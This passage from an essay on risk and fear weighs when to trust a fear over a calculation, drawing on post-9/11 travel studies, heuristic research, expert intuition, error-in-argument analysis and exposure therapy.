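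Both explanations may be partly right. Deaths per mile rose by 4.2 per cent on average across the states and by 10.7 per cent in the Northeast, as they would if people were driving worse. In the economists' model, more driving accounted for 185 of the 327 extra deaths a month, and the rest came from the higher risk per mile. If fear or stress makes people worse drivers, the usual death rate understates the risk to a frightened traveller who drives to avoid a plane.

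A shorter study, *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11* (Deonandan and Backwell, 2011), compared the 20 days after the attacks with the same days in 2000 and 2002. The rate of deaths hardly changed, but less severe injuries were significantly more common than in 2000. A small rise in deaths would be hard to detect over so short a period. About 2,300 Americans die on the roads in 20 days, so a 3 per cent rise, roughly what Gigerenzer found for late 2001, would add about 70 deaths. Chance alone can easily move the difference between two years by that much.

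People may also have avoided airports for reasons other than fear, such as longer security queues. The extra security was partly a response to the same fear, and it was expensive. Ayton and colleagues cite an estimate by Stewart and Mueller that the increase in American homeland security spending cost between $64 million and $600 million a year for each life saved, whereas regulators normally accept $1 million to $10 million. That estimate depends on how many attacks the spending prevented, which nobody can observe.

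### Was it a mistake at the time?

As Ayton and colleagues note, someone who refused to fly in October 2001 did not know whether the attacks would be repeated. Fourteen weeks after the September attacks, a man tried and failed to blow up an American airliner in flight. A base rate from the 1990s would have been a poor guide if hijackings had become common.

Sivak and Flannagan compared the risk of flying, including the deaths on the hijacked planes, with the risk of driving on rural interstates, the safest roads. Driving the length of an average flight was about 65 times as dangerous as flying it. Flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if a disaster on the scale of 11 September had happened about once a month.

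Flying could be safer than driving even for a traveller who thought this might happen. Suppose she thought there was a 10 per cent chance that such a disaster would happen every month from then on, and a 90 per cent chance that flying would stay as safe as it had been over the past decade. Her expected risk would be about 0.6 in a million from the flight and about 5 in a million from the drive, so driving would still be nearly nine times as dangerous. Staying at home was safer than either, so this comparison is an argument against driving instead of flying, not against cancelling the trip.

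### Madrid: fewer trains, no extra driving

On 11 March 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. López-Rousseau (2005), in *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, found that train travel in Spain then fell by about 5 per cent for two months, without extra deaths on the road. Highway traffic and fatal accidents also fell.

López-Rousseau used national figures, but *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks* (von Winterfeldt and Prager, 2010) includes a study by Thomas Baumert of buses and the metro inside Madrid. On the day of the bombings, metro journeys were about 21 per cent below the average of the three previous working days, and bus journeys were about 8 per cent below. The next day both were higher than usual, probably because huge crowds travelled to a demonstration against the attacks. Baumert could not get figures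 for the short-distance trains that the bombers had attacked, but he found no lasting rise in metro or bus journeys, which suggests that people who avoided trains mostly made fewer trips.

One explanation for the difference from the United States is that Spaniards had lived with terrorism for decades and were less alarmed by it. Evidence from elsewhere counts against this as a general rule. Londoners had also lived through decades of bombings, yet they avoided the underground after the 2005 attacks. Stecklov and Goldstein (2010) found in *Societal responses to continued endemic terror* that attacks in Israel still affected driving several years into a wave of violence.

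The other explanation is that Spaniards had less opportunity to drive. Spain had 586 registered cars per 1,000 people in 2004, while the United States had 808 in 2001. The comparison between American states is better evidence for this than the comparison between Spain and the United States, because the two countries differ in many other ways.

### London: from the underground to the bicycle

On 7 July 2005, bombers killed 52 people on three underground trains and a bus in London. Taking a car into the centre was expensive and parking was scarce, so few commuters could easily switch to driving. Newspapers reported a surge in bicycle sales, and Ayton and colleagues investigated whether it led to more accidents.

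Researchers fitted a trend line to other years' figures for each month or four-week period and compared its predictions with what happened after the July 2005 London bombings. From the time of the bombings to March 2006, people made 55.6 million fewer underground journeys than predicted, a drop of 7.1 per cent. The number of cyclists counted on main roads was 10.6 per cent above prediction. In the second half of 2005 there were 1,604 cyclist casualties, including injuries, which was 214 (15.4 per cent) more than the 1,390 predicted. Casualties in cars were slightly below prediction.

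Other researchers confirm the fall in underground travel, though its size depends on the area and period. Prager, Beeler Asay and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring Reductions in London Underground Passenger Journeys Following the July 2005 Bombings*, allowed for weather, the economy and reduced service, and found an 8.3 per cent drop over four months. An earlier version of that analysis, in von Winterfeldt and Prager's report, attributes about 82 per cent of the lost journeys to a heightened sense of risk. That figure is the share left after accounting for other causes, since nobody measured the sense of risk directly. For central London, What Works Growth's *COVID–19* (2020) gives an initial fall of 22 per cent, or 14 per cent excluding the closed stations.

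Some of the rise in cycling may have come from drivers avoiding the charge for driving into central London, which went up from £5 to £8 on 4 July, three days before the bombings. The increase cannot explain the fall in underground travel, since more expensive driving should have led more people to take the train.

The 214 extra casualties are less certain than the fall in underground journeys. Barbara Fasolo, Zhifang Ni and Lawrence Phillips, in the same report by von Winterfeldt and Prager, compare the second half of each year with the first, because cyclists usually have more accidents in the second half. By their count, the ratio of cyclist casualties was 1.13 in 2005, within the range of 1.09 to 1.16 for the previous three years. But Ayton and colleagues' totals for 2005 give a ratio of 1.24. The two teams must have used different counts for the same city and year, and until someone reconciles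 them, the extra injuries are only probable.

Neither team found extra deaths. Twenty-one cyclists died in 2005, compared with eight in 2004, but there had been 20 in 2002 and 19 in 2003. The rise in 2005 also began in the spring, before the bombings.

Changing to a bicycle raised a commuter's risk of dying on the way to work. Ayton and colleagues cite 9.44 deaths per billion underground trips in London in 2004, mostly suicides and trespassers, and 152.7 per billion bicycle trips. Londoners made about a billion underground journeys a year, so even if all 52 victims of the bombings had been on the underground, the attack would have added about 50 deaths per billion trips. Even in a year with one such attack, cycling would be about two and a half times as dangerous per trip. The exercise might make up for that, since researchers in the Netherlands found that the health benefits of cycling outweigh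 its risks. But Ayton and colleagues know of no equivalent evidence for London, where the air was dirtier and the roads more dangerous.

### When there is no substitute

Sometimes people do not avoid the danger. In March 1995 a cult released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people. Prager, Fasolo and Ni found no significant fall in passenger numbers. They suggest that commuters had few other ways to get to work, and that the Kobe earthquake, which had killed more than 6,000 people two months earlier, may have made the attack seem smaller. The gas had also left the tracks and stations undamaged, so trains soon ran normally.

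Many Londoners could skip a weekend trip more easily than a weekday one. In the first full week after the bombings for which Fasolo and colleagues give figures, underground use was 12.8 per cent lower than a year earlier on weekdays and 32.7 per cent lower at the weekend. A person who gave up a Saturday's shopping lost an outing but took on no new danger. A commuter who avoided the underground still had to get to the office another way. The bus, with 4.89 deaths per billion trips in 2004, had a much better safety record than the bicycle, but the bombers had attacked a bus too.

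## When reasoning against a fear is the weaker guide

Reasoning against a fear, even careful reasoning, can be a worse guide than the fear itself when it has little evidence behind it. Americans who drove long distances in late 2001 to avoid flying would have been safer if they had trusted the accident figures over their fear, but that comparison rested on years of records and took only a few lines of arithmetic. Most arguments against a fear have much less support, such as a hiker's reasons for stepping onto a ledge or a roofer's for doing a ten-minute job without a harness.

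### When more information gives a worse answer

Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that a mental shortcut can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even when there is no shortage of time or information. They call such cases less-is-more effects. People usually defend shortcuts on the weaker ground that thinking harder would give a better answer, but not one good enough to justify the effort. If that were the whole defence, anyone with time to think should override the shortcut.

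Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The person goes through yes-or-no clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, starting with the clue that has most often pointed to the right answer. The person stops at the first clue that separates the two cities and ignores the rest. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every clue a weight and adds them up.

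Gigerenzer's research group compared take-the-best with regression on twenty sets of real data, fitting each method to some of the cases and testing it on the others. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average and regression used 7.7. Regression matched the cases it had already seen more closely, but take-the-best predicted new ones better. When the researchers asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse. On the city problem, take-the-best also beat decision-tree programs and a method that looks for the most similar past case, whether the methods had learned from many cities or few.

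Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a standard result from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

A method's bias is the gap between the truth and the average answer it would give if run on many different samples of past cases. Its variance is how much those answers differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. A flexible method has little bias because it can fit almost any pattern. But when the sample is small, it also fits that sample's chance features, so its answers vary widely.

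Suppose that a trail has 10 accidents in a typical year. A rule of thumb always gives an estimate of 12, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its mean squared error is 4. A careful estimate from a few years of records is right on average but typically off by 3, so its mean squared error is 9 and the rule of thumb is better. With four times as many records, the careful estimate is typically off by 1.5, so its mean squared error falls to 2.25 and it becomes the better guide.

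Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days. The more bends a curve could have, the better it fitted its sample, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) best predicted the other days. In an artificial version, where they knew the true pattern was a curve of degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could have matched the true pattern exactly.

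Extra information is therefore most likely to mislead when past cases are few and each clue is weak. Research on an even simpler rule, which counts the clues for and against and weights them equally, found that it did well when the clues explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, overlapped with one another, and numbered at least one for every ten past cases. Simple rules sometimes do worse than more complex ones. In one of Gigerenzer and Brighton's artificial environments, a version of take-the-best that allowed for overlap between clues predicted better than the original.

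These results favour simple guides, which can be statistics as well as fears. The traveller's figure of one death per 80 million boardings uses a single clue and draws on a huge number of past cases. She would be more likely to go wrong if she set it aside to weigh the age of the plane, the weather and the look of the pilot. The hiker's argument, by contrast, combines the width of the ledge, the grip of her boots and how well last summer went, and she has hardly any past cases to show her how much each should count.

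The tests also counted every wrong answer as equally bad, which is a poor description of danger. Nesse's impala is right to run even though most of its alarms are false. Less-is-more effects therefore show that a more elaborate argument is not automatically better, but they don't show that fears are accurate.

Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, describe a way of sorting heart-attack patients that asks at most three questions. A patient whose systolic blood pressure falls below 91 is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient under 62.5 years old is at low risk, and an older one is at high risk only if the heart is beating too fast. These questions sorted patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods. But researchers had to work through patient records to find the right three questions, so a doctor who uses them relies on that earlier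 analysis. Natural selection may have done something similar in shaping the fear of heights, although nobody has been able to test that fear the way one can test a medical rule.

### Two traditions and their quarrel

Psychologists in the heuristics-and-biases tradition, which follows Tversky and Kahneman, measure judgements against logic and probability theory. By that standard, ignoring a base rate is a mistake even if it does no harm on that occasion, and the remedy is to calculate. Gigerenzer and others instead judge a rule by how well it works in the surroundings where people use it, a standard they call ecological rationality. They see nothing wrong with a rule that breaks a law of probability but regularly gets people what they need. Gigerenzer and Brighton also object that researchers use mere labels, such as "availability", in place of exact models. The sampling theory of Lieder and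 colleagues is one attempt to supply such a model.

The philosopher Rebecca Brown gives the example of a doctor who can say either that 90 per cent of patients are alive five years after an operation or that 10 per cent are dead. More people accept the operation when they hear the first version. One side of the debate considers this an error, because the two statements describe the same facts. Gigerenzer replies that patients want to know whether they are better off with the operation than without it, which neither statement tells them. A doctor who mentions survival is probably recommending the operation, so the wording gives a sensible patient useful information.

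Both readings can be right about different patients. Samuels, Stich and Bishop (2002), in *Ending the Rationality Wars*, argue that most of the dispute between the heuristics-and-biases tradition and evolutionary psychology, in which they include Gigerenzer's work, can be resolved in a similar way. They use a problem that researchers gave to staff and students at Harvard Medical School. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. What is the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease? Out of 1,000 people, about 50 healthy people and the one patient will test positive, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the Harvard group gave an answer close to that, and 45 per cent said 95 per cent.

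The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby later rewrote the problem in numbers of people, and 76 per cent of their participants answered correctly. Cosmides and Tooby took this as a sign that people reason well about chance when the information comes as counts, which is how our ancestors would have met it. Samuels and colleagues point out that if the answers improved, the earlier ones must have been worse by the same rules of probability that Tversky and Kahneman had used. Tversky and Kahneman, for their part, had always accepted that shortcuts often give the right answer. Samuels and colleagues think each side sounded more extreme than it was because both tended to leave out words such as "often" and "many".

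The anthropologist Dan Sperber's distinction between the proper and actual domains of a mental mechanism fits inherited fears well. The proper domain is the information that natural selection shaped the mechanism to handle, and the actual domain is everything that sets it off. For the fear of heights, the proper domain is drops that a person could fall down, while the actual domain also includes glass floors and the virtual plank in the London experiment. Researchers on both sides can agree that the fear works well in its proper domain and badly in some of the rest of its actual domain.

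That settles most of the factual dispute, but someone who cannot tell whether a situation belongs to the proper domain still has to decide whether to trust the fear or the calculation by default. Bostrom and Sandberg's test helps if the person can say what has changed since the fear evolved. Otherwise, it helps to ask how the fear or the calculation could have become reliable.

### When an intuition deserves trust

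In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to find where they disagreed about expert intuition. Gary Klein had spent his career studying experts who make good decisions quickly. Fire commanders, for example, usually think of one plan, imagine it unfolding and carry it out if it seems to work. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could tell who would do well. The training school's results showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

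Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were surprised to agree on nearly everything. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable signs of what will happen next, and the person must have had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Fires and illnesses meet the first condition fairly well, but the long-term course of politics does not. Experts who forecast it did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

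Confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold. Kahneman and Klein stress that good and bad intuitions feel the same. Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, one doctor was known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease he had predicted. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

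Kahneman and Klein were writing about professionals, so applying their conditions to inherited fears takes an extra step. If a fear evolved, the practice took place over many generations. Ancestors who were careless at an edge left fewer descendants, which is slow but clear feedback. Babies then get their own practice as they learn to keep their balance by moving about. There is therefore strong reason to trust the fear of an unguarded drop.

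| Response | Does the cue reliably go with the danger? | Has there been practice with clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Fear at an unguarded edge | Yes | Yes, among ancestors and in early childhood |
| Fear of a snake-like shape, where venomous snakes live | Often enough, given how bad a bite is | Probably, among ancestors |
| Fear during a flight | No, since engine noise and bumps hardly ever mean a crash | No |
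| Calm on a familiar ledge | No | No, because crossings almost always end well |

The last row matters most to someone who wants to override a fear, because confidence gained by ignoring a fear can come from a wicked environment. Suppose, for illustration, that each crossing of a ledge carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal fall. A hiker who crosses it 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never falling, and if she doesn't fall, she will probably feel that she has learned how to do it. Asking other people who cross it regularly won't correct this, because she can ask only those who survived.

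### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book on prediction influenced Kahneman, described a case in which any sensible person would overrule a formula. Suppose a formula uses facts about a professor to estimate a 90 per cent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. The formula could not have allowed for the broken leg, because such injuries are too rare to appear in its data.

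A fear can have the same kind of exception. A long drop is usually a good sign of danger, but not when the visitor is standing on tested glass. People think they have found such exceptions far more often than they occur. Suppose a rule is right in 90 cases out of 100, and someone overrules it 12 times, twice because of a genuine exception and ten times on a hunch no better than chance. The two genuine exceptions correct two errors. The rule was right in about nine of the other ten cases, so overruling it there corrects one error and creates nine. The person ends up right 84 times instead of 90, but will probably remember the two genuine exceptions.

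Comparisons of experts with formulas suggest that this is common. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine, that compared clinicians' judgements with those of a formula. The formula did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in 8, while the other 65 showed no difference. Part of the reason is that experts are inconsistent. In one experiment, a researcher had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from their scores on a personality test, then built a simple equation to imitate each one. The equation almost always did better than the clinician it imitated, because it gave the same answer to the same scores. Bishop and Trout conclude that experts would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and follow a simple formula.

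Most of those studies compare people's judgments with a formula's. A more direct test is to study people who can see a formula's recommendation and choose when to reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines judges in a large American city who decided which defendants to release before trial. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended release or detention, and the judges often overruled it. The study covers October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

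Judges were assigned to cases almost at random, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. The share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher with the judges' overrulings than under the algorithm alone. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 per cent of all judges did no better than if they had overruled it at random.

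The less successful judges reacted strongly to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, although the event was almost no evidence about those defendants' risk. A driver who becomes more afraid after passing an overturned car makes the same mistake. These judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

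The remaining tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm, so some people can identify real exceptions. These judges overruled it about as often as the others and in similar cases. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not use, while the less successful judges put more weight on race and other demographic facts. The better judges therefore did well by having relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and a visitor needs the same kind of information before overriding a fear.

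Other studies that Angelova and colleagues cite are mostly discouraging. Managers who often overruled hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees. Doctors who departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat usually had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

A fear can be either the rule or the claimed exception, so this argument does not favour fear in general. At an unguarded edge, the rule with a good record is to stay back, and a hiker who argues that she will be fine is claiming an exception. A passenger who feels that his plane will crash is also claiming an exception, because the rule with a good record for flights is to go by the accident rate. Both need something like a broken leg, a specific fact that plainly changes the outcome. A loose railing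 on a viewing platform is such a fact, but feeling lucky or unlucky is not.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument for ignoring a fear often ends in a very small number, which can make the matter seem closed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a number is the risk if the argument is sound. The person wants to know the risk, allowing for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

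P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million, to the risk. The total is therefore about one in 10 million, a hundred times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

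For many arguments, it is optimistic to assume only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers in biomedical journals would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals contained errors. In hospitals, where staff know that lives depend on their accuracy, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong.

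Ord and colleagues sort mistakes into those in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. The American designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb exploded with the force of 15 million tonnes of TNT instead of the 4 to 8 million they had predicted. Someone reasoning about a personal risk is most likely to make this kind of mistake, by leaving something out.

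A man afraid to walk across a frozen lake might look up how thick the ice needs to be, measure it near the shore and conclude that his chance of falling through is one in a million. (All figures here are invented.) Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the ice is much thinner farther out, and that he would then have a 1 in 20 chance of falling through. His real risk is about 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times his estimate. If falling through would be as bad as losing 5,000 hours, a half-hour walk round the lake is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 1 in 10,000. He should therefore walk round, although his original estimate would have led him to cross.

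The same correction hardly affects the woman deciding whether to fly. Her threshold for avoiding the plane was 1 in 82,000. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that she has badly misunderstood the accident figures. Driving would then be the better choice only if the risk, in the case where she is wrong, were above about 1 in 8,200 flights. At that rate planes would crash every day, and she would have heard about it. She could detect a large error in the airline figures from many separate facts, whereas the man at the lake has one measurement.

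Independent arguments greatly reduce the risk that comes from faulty reasoning. If two arguments each put a risk at one in a billion, and each has a separate one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, both will be wrong only one time in a million. If the risk is one in 10,000 when both are wrong, the possibility of error adds only one in 10 billion. For a glass platform, the engineers' load tests and the record of earlier visitors are nearly independent, because if the engineers had miscalculated, the floor could still have cracked under an earlier crowd.

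Ord and colleagues agree that, for risks of ordinary size, a mistake could equally make the true risk smaller, but there the correction makes little difference. When something is judged nearly impossible, though, almost any other estimate is higher. They also consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't cause a catastrophe. They answer that, without a plausible way for it to happen, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause one. Similarly, a bare worry that "statistics can be wrong" is no reason to drive, because it applies to the road figures too.

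Ord and colleagues developed the argument for disasters that could kill billions, such as those some people feared from particle colliders. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, a later discussion of the law, uses it to argue that the maximum risk from the Large Hadron Collider depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. Ord and colleagues say that an extra one in a million chance of a house fire would not justify this kind of analysis. For a personal decision, the correction matters when it could move the risk across the threshold, as it does on the lake.

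### Catching a convenient argument

People are most likely to overlook a flaw in an argument when they want its conclusion to be true. Ord and colleagues call this expectation bias, and note that it affects both advocates who want a project to be safe and protesters who want it to be dangerous. Someone deciding whether to override a fear usually has a preferred conclusion too, because they want either to see the view from the ledge or to have an excuse to stay at home.

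A useful check is to ask whether you would accept the same reasoning if it led to the opposite conclusion. A roofer who leaves his harness in the van might say that national figures do not apply to him because he is more careful than most. He can ask whether he would also accept that they do not apply because he is 58 and slept badly, which would be a reason for more caution. If only the first argument persuades him, he is probably responding to the conclusion. The check works for excessive caution too. A nervous flyer who dismisses the long-run accident rate because "you can prove anything with numbers" should also dismiss the report that the risk nearly tripled between 2024 and 2025. The check can expose double standards, but someone who accepts bad arguments on both sides will pass it.

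The person can also ask what happens if the argument is wrong. A modest argument is enough for an action one can undo, such as taking a first step onto a glass platform. Where a mistake could be fatal, as on a cliff path in fog, it makes sense to demand a second, independent reason or another person's opinion. Sometimes one can make a decision easier to reverse. The man at the lake could drill a test hole every few metres and turn back at the first thin patch. But caution can also be irreversible, as when a woman is too frightened to fly to her dying mother and loses the last chance to see her.

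Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, a method Klein devised for business projects. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed, and each takes two minutes to write down why. People think of more criticisms when they treat a bad outcome as certain than when they ask whether it might happen. The hiker can do this alone before stepping onto the ledge. If she writes "wet rock" and "rucksack caught on the wall", she can check two things her original argument may have left out.

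Finally, the fear may be a response to something the person has noticed but cannot yet name. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses could not explain how. Researchers went through cases with them and identified a set of signs, some not yet in the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Anyone who had ignored the nurses because they could not give a reason would have missed good information.

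A fear is more likely to carry information of this kind when it is unusual for the person who feels it. A passenger who is equally frightened on every flight would feel the same on a safe plane as on a faulty one, so his fear is no evidence of whether his plane is safe. Suppose instead that a walker crosses the same footbridge every day and feels uneasy on only 2 per cent of ordinary days. If the bridge were damaged, she would feel uneasy on 40 per cent of days, because she would half notice a sag or a change in the sound. (These figures, too, are invented.) Her unease is then 20 times as likely on a damaged bridge. If the chance of damage on any day is 1 in 10,000, it is about 1 in 500 given her unease. The bridge is still almost certainly sound, but it is worth a minute to look underneath before she crosses.

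## Acting against a fear and unlearning it

A traveller who has worked out that flying is much safer than driving may still be just as frightened at the departure gate, because fear and belief can change separately. Bentz, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a stand-alone, smartphone-based virtual reality exposure app to reduce fear*, had people with a fear of heights practise with a phone app and then climb a real tower. Those who had practised at home felt much less afraid on the tower than a comparison group, but the two groups hardly differed on a questionnaire about the danger they expected. With only 47 people, the trial could have missed a modest change in belief, though probably not one as large as the change in fear. Accident figures can therefore settle whether the traveller should board without reducing her fear, which she will probably lose only by flying.

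### How avoidance protects a mistaken fear

People who never go near the thing they fear get no evidence that it is safe. Ball and Gunaydin (2022) say in *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* that this is why avoidance keeps anxiety disorders going. The biologists Frazer Meacham and Carl Bergstrom showed in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* that even an animal that learns as well as possible can keep avoiding something safe for this reason.

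In their example, a fox comes across burrows one at a time. Each burrow holds either a rabbit, which is a gain of 1, or a badger, which is a loss of 1 because it hurts the fox without killing it. In good country a quarter of the burrows hold badgers, and in bad country three quarters do. The fox starts out thinking good and bad country are equally likely, and it has a 5 per cent chance of dying from other causes between one burrow and the next.

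A badger is three times as likely in bad country as in good, so finding one triples the odds that the country is bad. Finding a rabbit cuts those odds to a third. The fox's best strategy is to dig until it has met two more badgers than rabbits, then give up for good. By then there is a 90 per cent chance that it lives in bad country.

Some foxes in good country meet that many badgers through bad luck. Let x be the chance that a fox in good country, if it kept digging, would at some point have found one more badger than rabbits. This happens at once if the first burrow holds a badger, which has a chance of 1/4. If the first burrow holds a rabbit, the fox has to make up two places instead of one, which has a chance of x². So

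x = 1/4 + (3/4)x²

which gives x = 1/3. To get two badgers ahead, the fox has to get one ahead twice, and the chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11.1 per cent.

Meacham and Bergstrom report the same figure, with 11.1 per cent of foxes in good country wrongly believing it is bad after 20 burrows. In bad country only 0.2 per cent wrongly believe it is good, because hopeful foxes keep digging and soon meet more badgers. Each fox that wrongly believes good country is bad misses an average gain of half a rabbit at every later burrow, or about ten rabbits over the rest of its life. But a more hopeful rule would lower the average gain across all foxes, because foxes in bad country would lose more than these foxes gained.

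The trap is weaker but still there when the fox can listen at a burrow before digging. In this version, good country is where badgers are much noisier than rabbits. After 20 burrows, 8.8 per cent of the foxes in good country wrongly thought it was bad, and 4.5 per cent of those in bad country wrongly thought it was good. Some of the overcautious foxes had never met a badger and had only heard an unlucky run of noises.

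Researchers who study organisations had already described the same pattern as the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what has not will be biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially new or risky ones. Such a learner corrects overestimates but not underestimates (Denrell, *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*). Denrell and March found that learning more slowly reduces the bias but also means staying longer with options that are bad.

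This is a reason to suspect a fear one has not tested for years, but only where the feared harm is survivable and would occur fairly often. Under those conditions, a fox that is too hopeful soon learns its mistake. A hiker who is too hopeful about a ledge may get no correction before a fatal fall.

### Exposure treatment, step by step

Exposure treatment breaks the trap by arranging encounters that are safe. Therapists do it in several ways. The version in Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014), in *Maximizing exposure therapy*, aims to make the difference between what the patient expects and what happens as large as possible. It can be followed with an invented patient who is afraid to stand at the rail of a sound balcony:

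1. **State the feared outcome and its probability.** "I will be anxious" is no use, because he probably will be. "I will faint within ten minutes" can turn out to be false. He puts the chance at 40 per cent.
2. **Stay for a time fixed in advance.** The time has to be long enough to test the prediction, and he stays whether or not the fear falls. One of Craske and colleagues' patients had unwanted images of suffocating his baby son. He was 80 per cent certain that he would try to do it if he rested his hand on the sleeping boy's neck for ten minutes. They chose ten because a shorter time did not raise his expectation.
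3. **Compare.** Afterwards he says what happened, what surprised him and how likely he now thinks fainting would be if he did it again.
4. **Repeat in varied settings.** He tries other balconies, at other times of day, alone, and not always in order of difficulty.

Patients also have to give up the props that make them feel safe, such as a companion, a phone or a pill. The evidence on props is mixed. People with a fear of contamination who used hygienic wipes after each exposure did no worse than those who did not use them, and studies of claustrophobia found no harm from keeping a prop available. Craske and colleagues still advise giving up props, gradually if the patient would otherwise drop out.

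They also advise against reassurance just before an exposure, such as "I am unlikely to be bitten by the dog", because it makes a harmless outcome less surprising. The patient can still work out the risk earlier to decide whether the exposure is safe enough to try. After that, the patient doesn't need to go back over the figures.

Someone has to check the rail before the man starts exposure, because a few safe visits are almost no evidence about a rare danger. Five calm visits are good evidence against his prediction, because if he really had a 40 per cent chance of fainting on each visit, he would get through all five without fainting only 8 per cent of the time. But he would get through five visits safely 99.95 per cent of the time even if the rail had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving way on each one. Exposure would probably make him less afraid of a rotten rail too.

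### Fading fear or a competing memory

An older account explains exposure as habituation, meaning that fear wears off when a person stays with its cause long enough. *Positive and negative affect influence learning during exposure therapy* (Rosenberg, Treanor and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that compared the two approaches in people with panic disorder or social anxiety. In the habituation group, patients listed their feared situations from mildest to worst, repeated each exposure until fear had halved or 45 minutes had passed, then did exactly the same exposure at home. In the other group, patients rated the probability of the feared outcome before and after each exposure and varied the homework.

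On the newer account, the patient keeps the old association between balconies and disaster but learns a second one, that balconies are safe, which competes with it. Craske and colleagues point out that how much fear drops during a session does not predict how afraid a person will be weeks later, which is hard to explain if the drop is what treats the fear. In one study of people with a fear of heights, a single exposure every two days gave as much lasting benefit as repeated exposures every day.

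A standard model of learning, named after the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, shows how the old fear can survive. In the model, a person adds up the harm that each thing present leads him to expect. After every visit, his expectation for each of those things shifts by a fixed share of the gap between the total and what happened. Suppose that he starts by expecting harm of 80 from the balcony and 0 from having his therapist beside him, that nothing bad ever happens, and that the share is a quarter:

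| Safe visits | Balcony | Therapist beside him | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | −20 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | −30 | 20 |
| 3 | 45 | −35 | 10 |
| Many | 40 | −40 | 0 |

The man's fear disappears when the therapist is on the balcony with him. If he were there alone, he would still have half of it, because he has partly learned that the therapist keeps him safe. He can get rid of the rest by going alone.

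Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, use models of this kind to explain three ways fear comes back: in a new place, with the passing of time, and after a fresh bad experience. To explain the effect of time, they assume that what the person has learned about safety fades. If the therapist's −40 faded to −20, the man would be somewhat afraid again even with her beside him. Craske and colleagues give the example of a person who is much less afraid of flying by the end of treatment and then does not fly. That fear is likely to return, and it may also return after an unrelated shock, such as a car crash.

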